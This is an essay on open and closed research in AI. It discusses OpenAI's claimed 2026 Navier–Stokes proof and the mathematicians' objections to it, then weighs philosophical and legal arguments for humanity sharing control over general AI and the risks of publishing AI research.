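The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample. The United States Army took it over in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The project had about $2 billion, a single goal and many of the best physicists alive, and it could pay to pursue several methods of making bomb material at once within one organization. But the secret work started from open science, because German chemists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939. The project was also fairly open internally. At Los Alamos, where the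 bomb was designed, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists discuss the whole problem with one another in regular meetings, although the Army preferred that each group know only about its own work.

Secrecy can slow innovation even when it achieves its purpose. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) examined more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology hidden, but they also held back commercial use and follow-on inventions, and companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960.

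Investors also fund work that might otherwise not happen when they expect exclusive rights to the results. Celera's investors funded sequencing because they expected to sell access, and a few months after the company launched in 1998, the public project moved its completion target two years earlier, to 2003. Celera's restrictions reduced research on its genes by a fifth or more, but the business plan that included them may have given everyone the genome sooner. Williams's estimate does not measure what would have happened if Celera had never existed, because it compares Celera's genes with genes already in the public domain.

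### Open transformers and closed scaling

AI has advanced through both open and closed research. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model the following year. Google had given away what became a competitor's most important technology. Arrow would have predicted this, and it gives companies a reason to publish less. OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training data in some detail in 2020, but withheld such details for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

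Progress continued after companies stopped publishing their research, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came from closed laboratories. But secrecy probably gave companies less of a lead than they hoped, and it led to duplicated work. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published both the weights and an account of the training method, so other groups could build on it directly. Neither company's customers had to wait long for a reasoning model, but researchers outside OpenAI learned the method from DeepSeek.

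*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The biggest frontier developers were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. The 2025 edition changed some of its questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group. Many of the disclosures that earn credit would not help anyone build a better model, so the index measures accountability at least as much as open science.

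### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 a closed laboratory claimed one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *f* any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof either that smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth or that they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a breakdown in which a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

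The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how the proof deals with the main difficulty, which is that the collapsing vortex satisfies the equations only approximately and the error becomes infinite at the moment of breakdown. The proof adds small, rapid oscillations whose average effect cancels most of the error. Further oscillations and adjustments reduce the remaining error again. After infinitely many rounds, only a smooth force remains.

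OpenAI used an unreleased model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, it assigned groups of AI agents to every open one. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. OpenAI researchers told Science News that running so many agents had cost millions of dollars (*AI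 may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

The way OpenAI ran the search counts against the idea that only an open community can solve hard problems. The company encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then later collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. This is close to what Polanyi recommended, except that a company did it in private and somebody was in charge. A developer with enough compute can apparently now run many agents of its own and let them share results with one another, without sharing anything with outsiders.

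The agents still relied on outside science. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and mathematicians had been publishing on the problem for decades. The rumour had also leaked from other people's research. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. According to Scientific American, the two had used language models to find a breakdown in the Euler equations on 15 August, had checked it in Lean, and were trying to turn the models' barely readable explanation into something other mathematicians could follow. They had not published either. The case therefore compares a small team that meant to publish once it understood its result with a company that could afford thousands of agents and was willing to publish before anybody understood the proof, so it isn't a contest between an open team and a closed one.

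### What mathematicians objected to

*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the result on a press call before outsiders had seen the proof. OpenAI then released a written proof and the Lean code, so it did share the finding in Merton's sense. It also acknowledged Alpöge and Buckmaster's priority on their version of the Euler problem and said it would not claim the Clay prize. Mathematicians complained mostly about how OpenAI had obtained the result and the state in which OpenAI presented it.

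Some concerned confidentiality. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication and that nobody had accessed specific user data. But the pair had used OpenAI's products, and the company could not rule out that de-identified data from that use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. OpenAI added that the two proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result involves no outside force. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, the dispute will have made mathematics more secretive.

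Others objected that they had learned little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but struggled to get any ideas out of it. James Maynard of Oxford was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. He thought the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together, but that people's decisions had turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but raised questions about credit and open access to research tools.

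In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Koukoulopoulos (2026) warned of a two-tier system in which the strongest models are available only to people whom AI companies employ or select, whatever anyone else is willing to pay. He also cited Julia Stadlmann, who worked for two years to improve a record on gaps between prime numbers and saw AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. He worries that young researchers will stop getting the recognition that Merton's system relies on to reward them, though he doesn't want anybody to withhold stronger results.

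OpenAI approached several prominent mathematicians about an advisory board, and they chose to set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). After a survey that drew over 600 replies, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. If companies continue, it asks them to name the model, publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, and pay for making the proofs understandable. It also asks them to report how many problems of similar difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. Without that number, nobody outside the company can estimate *q*, the chance that one more attempt will succeed. AGMAI can only advise, and according to NPR, OpenAI said from the start that the group would have no say over the pace of the company's mathematical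 work.

OpenAI has since been less open about at least one result. On 26 October it announced a partial solution to another Clay problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. Smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that a day earlier AGMAI had advised companies not to choose who sees results first, because doing so creates unequal access and lends the company the experts' reputation. The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof, which its members said they did not fully understand. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* found no explanation for the secrecy.

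The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, an AGMAI member, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He said Balaban's programme was very complex but had no obvious obstacles. This is the parallel-search argument, but Balaban's case also shows that publishing a difficult idea isn't enough if too few people have the time or skill to continue it. AI agents can now do that work for whoever can pay for them.

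### How far others have checked the proof

The Lean check gives strong evidence that the theorem is true, provided the statement in the code is the real Navier–Stokes problem. It is much weaker evidence that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the code needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The team showed how this can happen by giving GPT-6 Astra a false proof about a cubic polynomial, which wrongly factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asking for a Lean version. Astra produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the code ran might have concluded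 that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch still matters for openness because other researchers learn from the written argument, which the Lean certificate doesn't verify. A summit of 32 mathematicians came to a similar view in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing mathematical practice, with subject experts guiding the work.

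Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have done the most thorough human work on the written argument. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) calls OpenAI's work "a major advance" on the problem and rebuilds the collapsing vortex with a new and clearer model of its core. Part II, which followed in November, covers the oscillations and simplifies some of OpenAI's steps. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, and their two papers run to more than 250 pages, well over the length of the original. This is ordinary error correction and reuse by outsiders, and it was possible because OpenAI had published the argument. Others started even sooner. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) appeared in the same month as OpenAI's proof, cites both the manuscript and the code, and used GPT Astra to help develop and check its arguments.

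So by late November 2026 the theorem looks very likely to be correct. Specialists have reconstructed the written argument in detail, though a sympathetic reconstruction is not independent refereeing. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in an approved academic outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance, so the institute could not recognise the proof before autumn 2028.

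Alpöge and Buckmaster may by then have proved a stronger result than OpenAI's. On 20 November they posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that their Lean code states the right problem, and that they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

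## Does everyone have a claim to a say over general AI?

OpenAI's agents took 88 hours on a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so the case for sharing control of general AI can hardly depend on the idea that nobody will build it alone. The case needs a moral premise, and its supporters usually rely on one of four arguments.

| Argument | Claim about AI | Moral principle | Conclusion |
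|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Developers make general AI from humanity's writing and publicly funded science | People who help to make something have a claim on it | Everyone has a claim on general AI |
| Affected interests | General AI will change nearly everyone's life | People should have a say in decisions that change their lives | Everyone should have a say over general AI |
| Imposed risk | Building it could cause a worldwide catastrophe | Nobody may expose others to catastrophe without their consent | Nobody may build it without everyone's consent |
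| Common good | Superintelligence would endanger everyone and could produce enormous gains | Those who share a danger should share the gains | Developers should build it only for the benefit of all |

A claim on general AI could be a claim to some of the money it makes, a vote on how it develops, or a power to stop it. An argument that supports one of these claims may not support the other two.

### Contribution

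The factual premise is mostly right. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and governments paid for much of the research behind them. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made a version of this argument when he said that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and called for a global governance framework based on consensus.

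But the moral principle covers almost everything people make. A novelist learns her language from others and a drug company relies on public research, but readers and patients don't get a vote on the next novel or drug. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, accepted the argument in its widest form. In *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000) he estimated that at least 90% of income in rich countries comes from social capital, meaning the knowledge and institutions that people inherit or hold in common. He proposed a flat tax of 70% to pay for government programmes and an equal basic income, but he didn't propose that the public should run the companies.

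People have also contributed very unequally. About a quarter of the world's population is offline and has written almost nothing that a model could learn from. If contributions earned votes, English-speaking professionals would get most of them and the world's poorest people would get very few, so contribution is a poor basis for giving everyone a say. Payment is a better reward for contributing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated copies. They received no say over Anthropic's models, and few seem to have expected one.

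The factual premise may also become less true. In a talk abstract, Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, predicts that future systems will learn from their own experience instead of from human data (Sutton, in *The future of AI*). If he is right, less of what the most powerful systems can do will come from human writing, although they will still build on publicly funded research.

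So contribution is a reasonable argument for shared benefits, probably through taxes. It gives little support to shared control and none to a veto.

### Affected interests

Finlay (2026) states most of this argument in her title, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) argues that people will lose jobs all over the world, perhaps most of all in countries that export the kinds of services AI agents are learning to perform, while a handful of companies from two countries hold the infrastructure and take the revenue. He also complains that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for governing AI in the summer of 2026, so the companies were designing their own regulators and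 no legislature had voted on the result.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against the moral principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Robert Goodin, who is sympathetic to the principle, raised a different problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it has been made. To be safe, a vote would have to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, so nearly everyone would vote on nearly everything.

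Goodin's difficulty is less of a problem for general AI than for most subjects, because general AI might affect everyone. Nozick's example depends on the woman's special right to decide about her own marriage, and a company has no similar right to decide what happens to the world's office workers. But large effects alone are not enough to give someone a say in a decision. A shopkeeper can ruin a rival across the road without giving him a vote on how the shop is run, though the rival does have a vote on the laws under which both of them trade.

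Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. On this view, a translator in Manila has almost no claim to influence the tone of a chatbot, but a serious claim to influence the rules for automating most office work. This is the best of the four arguments for shared control. It supports shared control over the general rules and a few very large decisions, but not over the rest of a developer's work.

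Even then, a say can be much weaker than a vote. Finlay mainly asks for shared science and common measurements. She praises the United Nations scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states set up by resolution. Its 40 researchers published their first assessment on 1 July 2026. The panel lets many countries help establish the facts, but it cannot tell a developer what to build.

### Imposed risk

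The third argument is based on the danger general AI poses. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts think there is around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses, but the argument holds even if the chance is far smaller. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means an average of 800,000 deaths, and a government would be very unlikely to license a chemical plant that carried that risk.

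Taken literally, however, the principle would forbid ordinary life. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death, and if each pedestrian could refuse, one refusal would stop all traffic. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more workable rule, that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians put up with traffic partly because they also need ambulances and deliveries. By this standard, before a developer imposed a risk on people everywhere, it would have to show that they can expect to gain from it, since nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction afterwards.

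A harder objection is that waiting also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could cure many of the diseases that kill them, a veto would let people die who never agreed to the delay. But most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, and a patient can accept a dangerous operation for themselves but not for the whole town. Researchers can also develop medical AI without building superintelligence. These replies seem sufficient while the risk is large and poorly understood, but they would weaken if the risk became very small. The argument therefore supports a strong presumption against gambling with everyone's lives rather than an absolute ban.

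Imposed risk gives people a veto, but only over the decision to take a catastrophic risk. They have to hold it collectively because a veto for each individual would stop everything. Once developers could build general AI safely, imposed risk would be no reason to let the public decide who owns it or how to use it.

### Two declarations that ask for consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made this a political demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatories.

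Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. His description covers the demand for scientific consensus but leaves out the demand for public support. Under the Statement, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be forbidden if people did not want it. The risk argument alone cannot justify that. The justification must also appeal to affected interests, for example the idea that people should be able to refuse a world in which machines do nearly all the work, even if it is a safe one.

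The Statement doesn't specify how to measure public support, or in which countries. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, quotes its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as complaining that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK", and adding, "We did". The institute's poll, however, was of Americans. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on the basis of the last figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

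*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March, backed by 908 named people and 313 organisations. Its backers include Bannon, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. It repeats the Statement's two conditions, but asks for agreement that superintelligence "can be" done safely rather than that it "will be". This is weaker, since scientists might agree that a careful developer could do it safely while expecting the actual developers to be careless.

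The Declaration also asks for more than a veto. It says that people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates, and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". It doesn't explain how people in one country could hold a developer in another to these demands. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, supported the spirit of the principles and added that workers should help shape when and how the technology is developed. In a poll published with the Declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

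### Bostrom's common good principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". One of his reasons is fairness. Everybody would bear the risk, including people who have never heard of AI, so everybody should get some of the gains.

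Bostrom also thinks that accepting the principle in advance could cost a company little. It could keep its ordinary profits and promise to distribute only what it earned above a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year. A company that made $3 trillion in a year would keep $1 trillion for its shareholders and give away $2 trillion, or about $250 for each person alive. That would help the poorest people a great deal, but it would do very little for an office worker who had lost her job.

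By itself, the principle supports sharing the benefits of general AI, but not control over it. It tells developers whom to serve but doesn't give anyone else the power to check whether they do. A single company or a benevolent dictator could satisfy it without consulting anyone, and OpenAI's Charter made a similar promise while leaving the decisions with OpenAI. To get from shared benefits to shared control, one has to add the plausible premise that nobody can reliably know what benefits people, or which ideals they share, without asking them.

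### China's "international public good"

The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) similarly calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists would not normally call general AI a public good. One person's use of a model's weights doesn't use them up, but a company can keep the weights secret, and the chips that run the model can serve only so many users at once. If a developer releases the weights, the shortage of chips still limits how many people can use the model.

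The phrase seems to mean something closer to infrastructure that everyone should be able to use. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025), of Fudan University in Shanghai, reads the plan this way, as a call for large-scale use across industry, government and society. The plan encourages open-source communities and joint laboratories, but it also requires respect for national sovereignty and intellectual property. It promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

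Xi's speech in July 2026 made some of these benefits more specific. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. It will also open AI application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union. Xi announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, now existed in Shanghai. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes these measures as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance, but they can still be useful to the countries that receive them. Xi did not offer foreign governments a vote on what Chinese developers train, so the Chinese position is mostly a promise of shared benefits, and what it says about control concerns agreements between states.

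### The seabed and the Moon

International law has a stronger way of treating something as everyone's, the principle of the common heritage of humankind, under which an area or resource belongs to no state and an institution manages it for all. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed this for the deep seabed in 1967, when companies were becoming interested in the lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on it. He feared that the few countries with the technology would take them.

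The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention applied the principle to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No state can claim any of it, and the rights to its minerals belong to humankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on humankind's behalf and has to share the income fairly. The original rules went a good deal further than income:

- A company that wanted to mine had to identify two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company.
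- Miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market.
- The Authority could limit production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and most other industrial states did not ratify. They objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the cost of the Enterprise, and they expected developing countries to outvote them. A 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It removed the forced sale of technology and the production limits, ended the duty to finance the Enterprise's mines and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures. The Authority's Council now votes in groups, so the main consumers of the metals, or the main investors in mining, can block a decision. The agreement also guaranteed the world's largest economy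 a seat on the Council.

Most industrial states then joined, and the Convention now has about 170 parties, although the US Senate has never approved it. The principle of common heritage survived, but only after its supporters gave up many of the powers that made it expensive for the states with the technology. By 2025 no company had mined this part of the seabed commercially, so there was no income to share. In April that year President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences there under American law, without the Authority's approval.

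The Moon Agreement of 1979 did much worse. It calls the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining once it becomes feasible. The agreement had 17 parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. All three belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which says that exploration should benefit all countries but creates no institution to share the benefits. States have evidently been more willing to promise shared benefits than to accept an international authority.

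The metals on the seabed existed before anyone looked for them, whereas general AI will exist only if somebody pays to build it. Nozick thought this difference decisive. He argued that someone who takes the only waterhole in a desert leaves others worse off, but a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it does not, because the drug would not have existed without her. A rule that made general AI common property once it was built might also discourage people from building it, though some supporters of the rule would count that as an advantage.

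The difference is smaller than it looks, though. OpenAI and DeepSeek developed comparable reasoning models within months of each other, which suggests that developers are partly racing to find something others would soon have found anyway. The winner deserves credit for speed, but it's hard to see why a lead of a few months should earn permanent control.

States have also called some man-made things part of humanity's heritage. The World Heritage Convention of 1972 protects cathedrals and temples but leaves them under the sovereignty of the states where they stand and doesn't affect private ownership. Its parties accept a duty to look after the sites, but foreigners get no vote on how to run them. This is probably a closer legal model than the seabed rules for a technology that companies own and run on national territory. The seabed rules also had the advantage that Pardo made his proposal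 before anyone had seabed mines to give up.

### Makers' property rights

A developer can answer much of this by pointing out that its investors bought the chips and its engineers did the work, often through years of losses. Nobody who posted a recipe online is poorer because a model was trained on it. Owners normally have the right to decide what to do with their property, and investors will be less willing to take risks if outsiders can claim that right once the risky part is over. A government that can seize one company's work in the name of humanity can also seize another's for a worse reason.

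This is a good reply to the contribution argument but a poor one to the argument from risk, because property has never included a right to endanger the neighbours. The owner of a nuclear reactor needs a licence even if she designed and paid for every part of it. John Locke, whom defenders of property often cite, allowed people to take things from the common stock only where there was "enough, and as good" left for others. If general AI made most human work worthless, many people might end up worse off than if nobody had built it. Nozick would say that ordinary competition doesn't count as harm of this kind, but he was thinking of one seller losing customers to another.

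### Who could speak for humanity

Even if everyone has a claim, somebody still has to exercise it, and no one has been chosen to. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts for as much as India's, though Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion. If votes followed population, India and China would hold about 35% of them.

Many governments also have a weak claim to represent their own people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted 72% of the world's population as living under autocracies in its *Democracy Report 2025*. When such a government votes on humanity's behalf, its people are counted as represented even though it never asked them. It might even want a share of control over general AI to control its own population better. On this view, a world decision about AI would in practice be a deal between officials whom most people cannot remove from office.

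The objection is correct about existing institutions, but that doesn't give developers the right to decide instead. If a child has no guardian, a passing stranger does not gain the right to choose her school. The executives of a frontier developer answer to their boards and investors, who represent fewer people than almost any government.

The objection also has less force against a veto than against shared management. An institution would need to know what people want on thousands of questions to run general AI on their behalf, but it could refuse a catastrophic gamble knowing only that they haven't agreed to it. People may die while a mistaken refusal is in place, but a government can lift it later. It might not be able to undo a mistaken launch.

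### Sutton's case for decentralised cooperation

Sutton would object to central control of AI even if it represented all of humanity perfectly. He believes that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people" and that both need less central control. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports his 2025 speech at a conference in Edmonton, where he compared limits on computing power, attempts to align AI with people's goals and letters calling for a pause in AI with tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech. He found the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar" and thought both were based on fear.

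He wants decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In Shanghai he presented this as sturdier than a common purpose, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Trade works roughly this way, and so does a language, which millions of people improve without agreeing on its purpose. Asked at the National University of Singapore about developing AI behind closed doors for safety, he acknowledged that there are intuitions on both sides, but said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control" (NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*).

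Enforcing shared control carries serious risks. To make humanity's decision binding, some institution would have to inspect every large data centre and stop anyone who disobeyed. That institution, or anyone who took control of it, would have more power over AI than any company has now. Its mistakes would also apply everywhere, while independent developers at least make different mistakes.

But Sutton's ideal depends on people being free to stay out, and a farmer in Peru cannot opt out of a catastrophe that starts in California. Decentralisation may also increase the risk. If ten independent developers each had a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one causing it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Sutton's political argument therefore depends on his judgement that the fears are overblown, which Bengio and Hinton, fellow Turing Award winners, reject.

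He admitted in Edmonton that humans often "suck" at cooperation. AI development isn't especially decentralised now, with five American companies owning most of the world's AI compute, so his argument also counts against their dominance. It is most persuasive against a single world authority with wide powers. It is less persuasive against a narrow veto on catastrophic risks, particularly if several independent institutions must agree to use it.

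### What people say they want

Public opinion can show whether people want the control over AI that others claim for them, though not whether they have a right to it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best evidence across countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, left the rules to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People had to choose between the proposals, so they couldn't simply approve of everything.

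Proposals that put safety first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People also preferred governments to companies, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each, so an international proposal won about 51 or 52 times in 100. The preference for international rules was clearer for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

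Preferences differed between countries in ways the averages don't show. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. International rules would mostly have to restrain developers in China and the United States, the two countries where respondents didn't show a preference for them. Distrust of technology companies wasn't universal either, since Brazilians slightly preferred to let them regulate themselves.

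People are more enthusiastic when the questions are simpler. In 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions and found that over 75% preferred international coordination. The sample averaged fewer than 18 people per country, and it is easier to agree that countries should coordinate than to choose an international rule over a national one.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Fewer trusted the United States (37%) or China (27%), the two governments with the most power over frontier developers. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own government. None of these international surveys asked who should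 decide whether to build general AI, and people who want common rules for AI in policing might still want their own government to make that decision.

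## When does sharing AI research add to the danger?

Publishing AI research tends to increase the number of developers able to take a catastrophic gamble, which matters if people everywhere are entitled to refuse one. Somebody who wants to hurt others may also use a published method or model. But openness can do harm even when nobody has bad intentions. Rivals who learn from one another stay level, and a developer without a lead may decide that it doesn't have time to work on safety. And when many people hold a dangerous result, one of them is more likely to misjudge it and release it.

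### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication does more to help people who want to misuse a technology or people who want to prevent its misuse. They wrote after an argument about GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on ideas from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such models to guard against malicious uses. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding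 the original was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think software is a misleading comparison. When someone publishes a software flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Few other fields have these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. In the 1960s, a paper on enriching uranium would have helped India and Pakistan build nuclear weapons, but knowing how to design a centrifuge does not help anyone protect people from a nuclear attack.

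The danger of a publication depends on whether attackers could have discovered the same thing themselves, whether they can use it, whether a defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. Publication helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer releases. An original insight mainly helps strong groups that had not quite reached it, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training.

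Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody would want them to stop. Software that detects AI output could help, but attackers can use it too. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news, discarded the articles its own detector caught and found that the rest were harder to detect. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes mistake real voices for fakes.

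Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so they are not arguing against publication in general.

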